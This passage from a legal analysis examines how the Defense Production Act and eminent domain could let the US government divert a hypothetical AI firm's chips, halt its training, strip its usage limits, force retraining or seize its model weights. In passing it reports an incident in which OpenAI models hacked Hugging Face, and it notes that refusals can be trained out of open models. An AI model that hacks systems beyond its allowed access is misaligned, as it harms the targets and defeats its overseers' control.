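| A fifth from each | 24,000 | 16,000 | About 5 weeks | 30,000 (27%) |
| All from customer service | 30,000 | 10,000 | None | 60,000 (55%) |

The two-month delay is an estimate. Losing 10,000 chips for six months removes 60,000 chip-months of computing, which is as much as the full training cluster provides in two months. The estimate assumes that training slows in proportion to the chips removed. The delay could be longer because large training runs need closely connected machines, and engineers might have to reorganize the work.

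Larkfield would probably take most of the chips from training. At one cent per request, a chip serving customers at full load earns $3 an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, Larkfield loses $1 of profit for every hour without it. A chip used for training earns nothing until the new model is on sale. A company that feared a rival's next model might still take chips from serving customers instead.

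The cloud provider that owns the chips would lose little. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 chips bring in about $87 million over six months, whether the tenant is Larkfield or the navy's contractor. The provider could not use the order as a reason to charge the contractor more. It might have to move the work to more secure machines if the simulations were secret. If the order went to the provider and Larkfield sued for the missing capacity, the provider could use section 707 of the DPA as a defense. Whether the government would owe Larkfield compensation is a separate question.

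Larkfield could object that it unfairly bears the whole loss. Under Commerce's rules, no one should have to give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market." If its cloud providers own a million chips between them, Larkfield rents 5 percent of them. Its proportional share of the 10,000 chips would be 500, and losing those would delay its next model by about three days.

It could also object that the allocation order is unnecessary. The navy's contractor could place a rated order with the cloud providers, which would have to displace other tenants to find the chips. Before using allocation, Commerce would have to explain why a rated order would not work or would be too disruptive, which would be hard if the navy needed 10,000 chips and much easier if it needed half the chips in the country.

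### Taking capacity away from a training run

Suppose that, unlike the navy, officials want to use the allocation to delay Larkfield's next model because they think it will be dangerous.

Taking chips would not reliably stop the training run. If the government took 10,000, Larkfield could keep all 30,000 training chips and let its customers wait, as in the last row of the table. Even if the government took 30,000, Larkfield could move its remaining 20,000 chips to training. To be sure of stopping the run, Commerce would need a directive forbidding Larkfield to use any chips for it.

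The Institute for Law & AI describes two other ways to use Title I as a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements. Or it could order companies that did not meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous new models. The institute calls this "an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I" and considers it unlikely.

The text gives the government a real argument that it could use allocations to stop a model's training. Section 101(a)(2) does not require an allocation to increase the supply of anything. Under Commerce's own rules, a directive can make a firm "stop or reduce production of an item" or prohibit the use of particular facilities. National defense under the Act includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. If officials had good evidence that a model could shut down power grids,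 they could argue that stopping its training directly protects infrastructure. The institute also cites guidance from the government's DPA committee that the Title I powers can be used to protect against terrorism and cyberattacks.

The New Republic article *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* also argues that a president could restrict an AI company's work. It distinguishes such a restriction from President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1952, because the AI company would stay in private hands and because steelmaking did not threaten the state.

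The main objection is that Congress wrote the DPA to get things made. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, criticized President Biden's AI reporting rules for having no connection to the act's traditional goals of boosting production, stockpiling and acquiring goods. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that Congress in the 1950s almost certainly did not mean to give presidents licensing power over new technologies. The Institute for Law & AI considers the claim that the act covers production and not restriction "legally dubious," but it was discussing Biden's reporting rules, and an order to stop work is much further from the act's usual purpose than a request for information.

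History partly supports each side. The DPA has been used to ban particular uses of a material: during the Korean War, officials forbade manufacturers to use copper in various inessential products. But they did so to save copper for the military. If the government stopped Larkfield's training run and left the chips idle, no defense program would receive anything.

A more immediate problem is that Commerce's rules allow allocation only when defense programs can't get enough of something through priority orders, or when priority orders would disrupt the economy too much. The rules don't cover a training run merely because it is dangerous. Commerce could change them, but section 101(d) of the DPA requires the usual rulemaking procedure, which normally means publishing a proposal and taking comments. The department might claim an emergency exception to skip those steps, but Larkfield could then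 challenge the exception as well as the order.

The major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before reading a statute to grant vast power, would also hurt the government. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could reply that Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct industry. That reply is strong when the government is rationing chips during a shortage, but much weaker when it is deciding which models anyone may build. A 2026 Lawfare analysis similarly calls the DPA "an unlikely stable legal basis" for mandatory government vetting of models.

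An order to divert chips to an urgent defense project would therefore have a good chance in court, even if it also delayed a new model. An order that only stopped the model's training would probably fail under the current rules. The case is harder if officials want the delay and find a defense project to justify it. Judges usually defer to a president on what the national defense needs, but they might examine the order more closely if the project appeared only after the company had refused to slow down.

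### What Trump and others said in September 2026

This question became more pressing in September 2026, when several AI executives asked for government help in slowing AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on September 12, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him that weekend. President Trump acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

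On September 14, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News mentions the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a security risk and a temporary government ban on one of its models, neither of which was an allocation order. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reports that he also said the country already had the means to regulate and prosecute AI companies.

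Four days later, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported his position that the DPA and existing national security laws already let the government rein in AI threats. Outside experts warned that nobody had tested these Cold War tools on frontier models. Trump then floated an "AI Force" to support the industry and promised that the government would "also be looking for BAD" (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry*).

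Trump was right that the government has some power to act in an emergency. If he meant that the DPA lets him stop a dangerous model, the act's allocation power comes closest to allowing that, but he would be relying on its least tested use. The act's other powers would help less. A priority order can make Larkfield do other work first, but it does not forbid training with the remaining capacity, and a demand for information would not stop training at all.

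In July, a bipartisan group introduced a House bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security a separate power to order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bill would also require leading developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, and a company that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Knutsson's *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* (2026). By comparison, the maximum fine for defying an allocation order under the DPA is $10,000.

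## Ordering a company to drop its usage limits or retrain its model

Priority orders and allocations change who gets Larkfield's service and when. The Defense Department might instead order Larkfield to drop its usage limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, or to retrain its model to remove its refusals. The legal argument over both demands is mostly about whether the department is ordering something Larkfield already supplies or something new.

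No court has decided whether the DPA allows such an order, because the Pentagon never issued the one it threatened Anthropic with. It labeled the company a supply chain risk instead.

### What the Pentagon asked Anthropic to change

The Pentagon's demand was narrower than the stripping of Claude's safeguards that commentators often described, judging by the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the August 2026 ruling on the supply chain dispute from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

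The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes how the model behaves, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. The Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Claude Gov's monitoring software scored prompts for risk but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The court called the usage policy for the Pentagon's work "a purely contractual limit," which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

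In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage limits with a term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then threatened to use the DPA to get Claude without those two limits. It wanted different contract terms, not a retrained model.

The difference mattered in 2025, when commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Deleting a contract clause would not have made the model answer. Anthropic had to work with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

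### The government's case: same weights, different terms

The government could argue for an order to drop the usage limits in four steps:

1. Running a model to answer the department's requests is a service under the DPA.
2. Section 101(a) lets the president require anyone he finds capable of performing an order to accept it.
3. Larkfield is capable, because it already performs this service for the department every day.
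4. Deleting the two prohibitions would leave the weights, chips and staff as they were, so the department is ordering the same service on different terms.

Larkfield would have trouble disputing the first three steps. The fourth is contested, and Anthropic's own practice somewhat supports the government's position. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the Pentagon to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The government could ask why dropping two more limits would make Claude a different product when dropping those had not.

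The government could also use the allocation power. Rozenshtein notes that it could rely on the phrase "upon such conditions" to set the terms on which a company provides its model. Larkfield could answer that the phrase refers to conditions on the allocation, such as who receives a scarce material and what they may use it for. During the Korean War, officials used such conditions to restrict what buyers did with copper, whereas the department wants to use them to remove a restriction on its own use of the model.

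### The company's case: the limits are part of the service

Larkfield would reply that it sells its service only with the two prohibitions, so it does not supply a service without them. It could then cite two grounds for rejecting a rated order under Commerce's rules (15 C.F.R. 700.13(c)). One covers "a service not performed." The other covers a buyer who will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment," and a department that refuses the usage limits is refusing some of Larkfield's terms.

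The government might argue that "terms of sale" means matters such as price, delivery and warranty, not what buyers do with their purchases, or that terms a company negotiates with each customer are not "regularly established." The Anthropic record is mixed on the second point, because the company bargained away many limits but every version of its policy for the Pentagon contained the two in dispute.

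Larkfield's argument is stronger if the limits reflect what the model can safely do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The limit then resembles the maximum load marked on a crane. Painting over the number doesn't change the crane, but a firm that rents it out for heavier loads is offering a different and more dangerous service. The comparison works less well for surveillance. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but he also objected to the use itself, because existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

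Larkfield could also argue from the wording of section 101(a), which lets the president compel a company to accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority," meaning the priority of defense work over other work. On this reading, the power exists to stop companies from avoiding the priority rule by refusing defense orders. Larkfield had offered to serve the department first, on the usual terms, so the department would not need to compel acceptance to assure its priority.

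The grounds for rejection in 700.13(c) apply unless Commerce directs otherwise, which seriously weakens them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Courthouse News that the government might try to overrule a company that relied on them. Baker also notes that a president's own direction takes precedence over an agency's. The rule would therefore delay the department, since a defense secretary would need Commerce or the president to act first, but it would not give Larkfield lasting protection.

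Rozenshtein reports that Bullock did not think either side's argument was "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein himself thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. According to Baker, agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) think the DPA can force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker doubts this, saying that if Congress had meant it, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." Baker's objection helps Larkfield only if a court first agrees that a model without usage limits is a different product.

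The allocation route looks stronger under the statute than under Commerce's rules, which treat allocation as a last resort. The Pentagon would have had trouble showing it had no other options, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. The department would probably do better with an ordinary rated order, backed by a direction from Commerce that Larkfield may not reject the order over the usage limits. The government would then have a slightly better argument than the company, mainly because the model itself would not change.

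### Training the refusals out

Retraining is harder to describe as an existing service. The government's best support is the DPA's definition of services, which includes work on the development of "a critical technology item." Larkfield's model could well be such an item, and training it further is a kind of development. The government could also stress that section 101(a) covers companies *capable* of filling an order, whether or not they have filled a similar one before. A car factory, for example, may be capable of making ventilators even if it has never sold one.

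Larkfield's best text is again 700.13(c), which applies easily here. The department wants a set of weights that does not exist, made by a process that Larkfield does not sell. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, adds a technical reason for calling the result a new product. It argues that training shapes how a model reasons, so removing its safeguards produces "a fundamentally different system" that may behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. The paper applies this argument to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but it is a much better argument against retraining than against a change in the contract, which would not change how the model reasons.

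They may also overstate how much would change. Researchers have removed refusals from openly available models with a modest amount of extra training, and the models kept most of their abilities. But narrow training can have side effects in unrelated areas, so neither side could be sure in advance how different the new model would be.

A company's past conduct would also matter. Larkfield sells one model to everyone and can truthfully say it does no custom training. Anthropic made Claude Gov specifically for national security customers, so the government could argue that adapting a model's refusals for the military is a service Anthropic already performs. Anthropic would answer that it had adapted Claude only within limits it chose.

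The department might avoid the issue by asking for a model that already exists. AI companies often keep a version without trained refusals for their own safety tests. If Larkfield had one, it could no longer say the item did not exist, but it could still invoke the exception for items a company makes only for its own use.

The department could easily pay for the retraining. If the work takes 2,000 chips for six weeks at $2 per chip per hour, the computing costs about $4 million. The work also needs perhaps 30 engineers who understand the model, and the order could not stop them from resigning. If enough of them left, Larkfield could not meet the delivery date.

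The department would also have to define what it was buying. "A model that does not refuse" is too vague, because every model misunderstands some requests and refuses others for good reasons. The order might require the model to attempt at least 99 percent of 5,000 sample tasks. Larkfield could then meet the target with a model that does the tasks badly, unless the department also tested the quality of the answers. Compelling a shipyard to build a known design raises fewer of these problems, because an inspector can compare the ship with the drawings.

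Under the current rules, Larkfield has the better argument against an order to retrain its model. If Commerce overrode those rules, the outcome would depend on whether a court read the words "capable" and "development" as including a power to order new designs.

### The tariffs ruling and the major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts have become less willing to read general wording in a statute as granting large powers. The latest important example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), issued four days before Hegseth threatened Anthropic.

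President Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" importation during an emergency. The Court held, 6 to 3, that this did not include a power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied partly on the major questions doctrine. He gave several reasons for doubting that Congress had meant to delegate such a power:

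- No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century of existence.
- When Congress delegates tariff powers elsewhere, it mentions duties explicitly and usually limits their size or duration.
- The stakes were enormous. The government itself cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion.
- Taxation is one of Congress's core powers.

Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so only three justices applied the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine "appears more tenuous" after the case. Even if that is right, a weaker doctrine would not help the government much, because the other three justices ruled against it without relying on the doctrine.

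The government would answer that the DPA, unlike IEEPA, exists to let presidents direct industry. Roberts rejected a version of this argument when the government said that courts should read emergency statutes broadly because their purpose is to give presidents discretion. He answered that a law about major problems does not automatically delegate every major power its words might cover. So the DPA's general purpose would not exempt it from the doctrine.

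The DPA's specific words are more useful to the government. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, and imposing tariffs is not among them. Section 101(a) of the DPA expressly lets the president make a company accept and perform an order. The Court had upheld import license fees under an older trade law in 1976. In the tariff case, all six justices in the majority joined a part of the opinion that distinguished that law, partly because it had "sweeping, discretion-conferring language that IEEPA does not contain." The DPA has such language, including "upon such conditions" and "to such extent as he shall deem necessary or appropriate." But the trade law also explicitly mentioned duties, while the DPA does not mention designing a product to order.

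| | Tariffs under IEEPA | Dropping usage limits under the DPA | Retraining under the DPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power named in the statute | To "regulate" importation | To require acceptance of orders and set conditions on allocation | To require acceptance of orders for services, including development |
| Past use | None for tariffs | Many compelled orders, but no well-known case of rewriting a seller's limits on use | New products from willing firms, such as General Motors' ventilators |
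| Immediate scale | Most US imports | One company's contract | One company's model |
| Main power of Congress involved | Taxation | Military supply and commerce | Military supply and commerce |

The doctrine is a weak objection to an order that changes two clauses in one contract, but it becomes stronger if the government imposes such changes on the whole industry. In January 2026, Hegseth directed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. If the government used the DPA to impose that term on every leading developer, it would be setting national policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons through a procurement statute. An order to retrain a model is also more vulnerable to the doctrine, because the government would be claiming a power that Congress has never discussed in the DPA, the power to decide how companies design AI models.

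Judges might still give the president more room than they did over tariffs. Roberts accepted that Congress may intend to give presidents flexibility in national security matters, and the three dissenters would probably go further. Democratic senators Warren and Kim argued in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress passed the act to mobilize the country's resources for emergencies and national security. The government would agree and say it is doing that, so the argument does little to help Larkfield.

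### Apple's locked iPhones

The nearest precedent for ordering a technology company to weaken its own product comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction.

The best-known request followed a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the protections on one attacker's phone, including a feature that could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Apple refused and challenged the order. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case in March, so the courts never decided whether Apple had to write the software.

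The other important case was in Brooklyn and involved a drug suspect's phone. The phone ran an older operating system, and Apple could extract data from it without writing new software. Apple had helped with such phones before, but Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to order it to help with this one. He reasoned that the All Writs Act only fills gaps in the law and concluded, as Rozenshtein recounts, that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." He also found that Apple was too far removed from the suspect's crime, and the burden on it too great, to justify the order.

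The San Bernardino request resembles forced retraining, because Apple would have had to build something new that undermined its own product. The Brooklyn request is closer to an order to drop usage limits, since Apple already had the means to comply. Apple still won in Brooklyn, so its existing ability to comply did not decide that case. Larkfield could cite Orenstein's Brooklyn opinion, but other courts do not have to follow it.

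The government would be in a stronger position under the DPA than the FBI was. Orenstein's main objection was that Congress had not granted the power, but the DPA expressly grants a power to compel. The department would also be buying a service from one of its own suppliers at the ordinary price, whereas the FBI was asking Apple to help with a criminal investigation of someone else.

The rest of the analogy concerns what Congress has chosen not to do. In March 2026, a House committee voted 25 to 16 against an amendment to the DPA from Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The amendment would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. The government might cite the vote as a sign that Congress did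 not want to protect such refusals, but it is weak evidence because the amendment dealt with blacklisting and the vote was by one committee, not Congress as a whole.

### Whether training a model is a form of speech

Even if the DPA authorized forced retraining, the order might violate the First Amendment, which protects people from censorship and from being forced to express views they reject. This argument would help Larkfield only if its training choices count as expression.

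Larkfield would start with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court's majority recognized that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Larkfield could argue that it does something similar when it decides which answers its model should give. Anthropic could make this argument particularly directly, because it trains Claude to follow a set of written principles. Lee and colleagues think that a model's trained values are "arguably" expressive choices.

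*Moody* left much unresolved, however. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, and several justices doubted how far its reasoning extended. Justice Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide what is hateful. Larkfield could reply that its engineers made that choice when they trained the model. But the engineers chose general tendencies, and the model produces the words of each refusal.

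The compelled speech cases offer support to both sides. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. Larkfield would compare itself to the designer. The government would rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools challenged a law that cut off federal money to universities that kept military recruiters out. The Court unanimously upheld the law, holding that it regulated what the schools did, not what they said, and that they remained free to criticize the military.

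An order to drop usage limits resembles the requirement in *FAIR*. Larkfield would have to give the department access to a model, but it could still publicly oppose autonomous weapons, so the First Amendment adds little to its case against that order. An order to retrain the model is more like *303 Creative*, because Larkfield's staff would have to create something that behaves in ways that violate the company's principles.

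The opposing view is that model weights are a functional product, like an engine. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

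A court might be able to take different views of different tasks. Suppose Larkfield's model refuses to write a pamphlet urging residents to inform on their neighbors, and also refuses to match 40,000 phone locations to names. Making Larkfield train the model to write the pamphlet would force the company to help produce persuasive text. An order limited to matching phones to names would be easier to defend, because that task is data processing. The department would also usually keep its use secret, so few people would see the output and mistake it for Larkfield's opinion.

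Larkfield would have to combine its arguments carefully. To show that a retrained model is a new product, it would stress that the refusals are an engineering safeguard that keeps an unreliable model away from dangerous work. To show that retraining is compelled speech, it would stress that the refusals express its values. Both can be true, and Anthropic described its limits in both ways, but presenting a refusal as a safety feature makes it look less like an opinion.

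The speech argument could help Larkfield even if no court fully accepted it. When one reading of an unclear statute raises a serious constitutional problem, judges often adopt another reading that avoids it. A judge who was unsure whether training is expression could decide that the DPA does not authorize forced retraining, without ruling on the constitutional question.

### How a company would contest an order

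Larkfield's first step would be to reject the rated order in writing within the time allowed, citing 700.13(c). If Commerce then directed Larkfield to accept the order, the company could ask the department for an exception but would generally have to comply while it waited.

Refusing outright would be risky because willful disobedience is a crime. Rozenshtein, drawing on Bullock, thinks the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Section 706 of the DPA gives federal district courts jurisdiction over such disputes. The judge would have few precedents. Baker describes a "surprising lack of litigation" under the DPA outside foreign investment reviews, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

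Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply chain designation suggests how long a court challenge might take. The company sued on March 9, 2026, and Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. She put it on hold for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). She issued her final ruling on August 27. A company with a good case might get temporary relief in under three weeks but wait more than five months for a judgment.

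To get temporary relief, Larkfield would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm a court could not later repair, and that relief would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. Irreparable harm would be easier to show if the order required retraining. Once the department had the new model running on its own secure systems, a court could order it to stop using the model but could not undo the engineers' work. A court could more easily restore usage limits that the order had suspended. But if the department had Larkfield's model under an arrangement like Claude Gov, Larkfield could not see how the department was using it, and might never learn whether suspending the limits had made any difference.

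The public interest would be the government's strongest ground. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar training that environmental groups said harmed whales, giving great weight to senior officers' views on what the training required. A general's statement that troops needed Larkfield's model without usage limits would carry similar weight. But judges owe the government much less deference on what the DPA means, because the Supreme Court has required them since 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves.

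Judicial deference on the facts also has limits. In the August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but found that its entire rationale for the measures against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum. The court also counted the DPA threat against the government, because the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which contradicted treating it as a security risk. A DPA order would avoid that contradiction if the department issued it without first calling the supplier dangerous.

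The ruling also gives Larkfield an argument that does not depend on whether model weights are speech. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing its views on AI. If Larkfield's executives had criticized the department in the press shortly before the company received an order, Larkfield could claim that the order was punishment. The department's best defense would be evidence that it wanted the model for a particular military program and had begun planning the order before the criticism appeared.

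## Eminent domain over models, software and companies

The DPA lets the government direct how Larkfield uses its property, while eminent domain transfers ownership. Eminent domain therefore suits the last two demands better, a copy of the model weights and control of the company. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* cites a Washington Post report of a threat, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, to use powers that would force the company to share its technology. The Pentagon turned out to want different contract terms, so the dispute never tested whether the government can take a model.

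Besides payment, a taking requires a statute that authorizes it, a public use, and property to take. Larkfield would be very unlikely to win by arguing that its weights are not property or that national defense is not a public use. Its best argument is that no general federal statute lets an official condemn software or shares.

### Statutes that stop at land

The power of eminent domain belongs to the legislature. Merrill (2025), in *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”*, explains that the executive branch has no inherent power to condemn property, and that anyone other than the legislature needs clear legislative authorization to do so.

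The main federal authorization, 40 U.S.C. 3113, dates from 1888. It lets a federal officer who is already authorized to acquire real estate for a public use acquire it by condemnation. Section 3114 lets the government obtain title before trial by filing a declaration of taking and depositing its estimate of the price, but only for land and rights over land, such as easements. Another statute lets the military departments condemn land for training camps, munitions plants and a few other purposes.

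These laws could cover a data center, because it is a building on land. They don't clearly cover the removable servers inside, and they don't mention software. Federal court rules provide a procedure for condemning personal property, but an official can use it only if a separate statute authorizes the taking.

When Congress has wanted to take something other than land, it has usually passed a law about that particular thing. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government condemn uranium. In 1965, Congress authorized the attorney general to acquire evidence about President Kennedy's assassination, including Lee Harvey Oswald's belongings. In 1974, it took control of President Nixon's papers and tape recordings. Congress could pass a similar law about model weights but has not.

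Congress also has not passed a general law that lets the president condemn a company's shares. In 2008, the Federal Reserve demanded nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A trial court held in 2015 that the Fed had no authority to demand the shares. An appeals court threw out the ruling two years later because the shareholder who sued had no standing, so the question remains open.

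Whether a statute authorizes the taking also affects whether a court can stop it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that an owner cannot get an injunction against a taking "duly authorized by law" if the owner can sue for compensation. If Congress had authorized the department to take Larkfield's weights, the company would probably have to hand them over and seek compensation. Otherwise, Larkfield could ask a court to block the taking before it happened, which would be worth far more than compensation to a company trying to keep its weights secret.

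### What counts as public use

In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the Supreme Court gave judges only a small role in deciding what counts as public use. The owners of a department store in Washington, D.C., objected that their building was not a slum and that officials might pass the land to private developers. The Court let the city clear the whole area anyway.

*Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984) went further. In Hawaii, 72 private landowners held 47 percent of the land, and the state used eminent domain to transfer some of it to their tenants. The Court unanimously held that breaking up concentrated ownership was a public purpose, even though each plot went to a private person. Congress could apply similar reasoning to an industry in which a few companies own the leading models.

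In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that a Connecticut city could take homes for private development around a Pfizer facility. *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers* (Walayat, 2026) recounts that the development never happened and Pfizer left. After a public backlash, 45 states reformed their eminent domain laws. Those reforms limit the states and their cities, but not the Pentagon.

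Merrill thinks the debate about public and private purposes rests on a misreading of the Takings Clause. In his view, the words "taken for public use" identify the takings for which the government must pay, rather than limit the government to taking property for public use. On this reading, the clause requires compensation when the government makes someone transfer a specific asset as a "building block" in a publicly authorized project, but not when it takes property for another reason, such as collecting a fine or destroying contaminated food.

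On either reading, running Larkfield's model for the military is a public use. The two readings differ more if the department takes the weights and gives them to a rival. In *Kelo*, the Supreme Court warned that a city may not take property merely to benefit a particular private party, so Larkfield could argue that the department's defense purpose was a pretext. On Merrill's reading, the courts would ask whether Congress had clearly authorized the transfer and whether Larkfield would be paid, and would not examine the department's purpose.

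His reading is worse for Larkfield if officials seize a model to shut it down, because they would not be using the weights as a building block in anything. Merrill cites Justice Scalia's example of closing a nuclear plant that sits on an earthquake fault, for which the government would owe nothing. Courts might treat the seizure the same way if officials could show that the model was dangerous. Existing doctrine could lead to the same result, because it already exempts the government from paying when it acts to prevent some serious harms. The government would have a much weaker case for not paying if officials went on to use the model themselves.

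### Raisins, pesticide data and a toll bridge

The Takings Clause covers goods as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a New Deal program required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. The government could sell these raisins abroad or give them away, and the growers kept a right to any profit it made. The Supreme Court still found a taking, because the government had taken the raisins themselves. The same rule would apply if the government took chips that Larkfield owned.

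*Monsanto* extended the clause to trade secrets. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research data before they could sell their products, and the EPA later used one company's data to assess competitors' products. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that the agency would keep trade secrets confidential. The Supreme Court held that using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. It found no taking for data submitted after 1978, because companies then knew from a new law how the agency might use what they submitted.

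*Monsanto* is important for AI companies because trade secrecy is often the only legal protection their models have. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, argues that weights come from a mathematical process and so lack the human authorship that copyright requires. He also notes that the Supreme Court still cites *Monsanto* favorably, though it has not heard another trade-secret takings case.

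*Monsanto*'s holding on later data suggests a cheaper way for the government to get model weights. Congress could require developers to deposit a copy of every future model as a condition of selling it, and announce how agencies might use the copies. A company that then chose to sell its model would have trouble claiming that it had expected secrecy.

In *Horne*, the government similarly argued that growers who disliked the raisin program could sell their grapes for something else. The Court replied that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property. It distinguished *Monsanto* by remarking that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A frontier model that can help write malware is more like a pesticide in this respect. But Monsanto had to submit data about the safety of its product, whereas a company that deposited its model's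 weights would be handing over the product itself. A law that allowed the weights to be used only for safety testing would therefore be easier to defend than one that let the military run them.

Governments can also take a business's legal rights and customer relationships. In 1848, the Supreme Court let Vermont condemn a private toll bridge, including the owner's franchise to charge tolls. A century later, the Court required the government to pay for the customer routes of a laundry that the army had taken over during the Second World War.

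A contract is property too, but its owner may get nothing when the government takes something the contract depends on. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel from a mill, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output of steel plate. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. Larkfield is in much the same position, because it rents nearly all its chips. If the government condemned the cloud provider's machines, it would owe the provider compensation but might owe Larkfield nothing for its lost capacity. Larkfield would have a stronger claim if its agreement were a true lease of identified machines, because a lease is itself a property interest in the machines.

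### Oakland's attempt to take a football team

The fullest test of condemning a mobile business with mostly intangible assets is the Oakland Raiders case. The team played in the city's Coliseum under a license it could renew every three years. In 1980, after renewal talks failed, the Raiders announced a move to Los Angeles, and Oakland sued to acquire the whole team by eminent domain.

In *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders* (1982), the California Supreme Court held that neither the federal nor the state constitution distinguishes between tangible and intangible property. It rejected the Raiders' argument that nobody could condemn a "network of intangible contractual rights." A city has no inherent power to condemn property, but California had authorized each city to take "any property necessary to carry out any of its powers or functions." The court found that running a football team might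 be such a function, since cities already own stadiums, and sent the case back for trial.

That statute gives an Oakland official broader wording to rely on than section 3113 gives the secretary of defense. If Congress gave the Pentagon the same wording, most of Larkfield's argument about authority would no longer apply.

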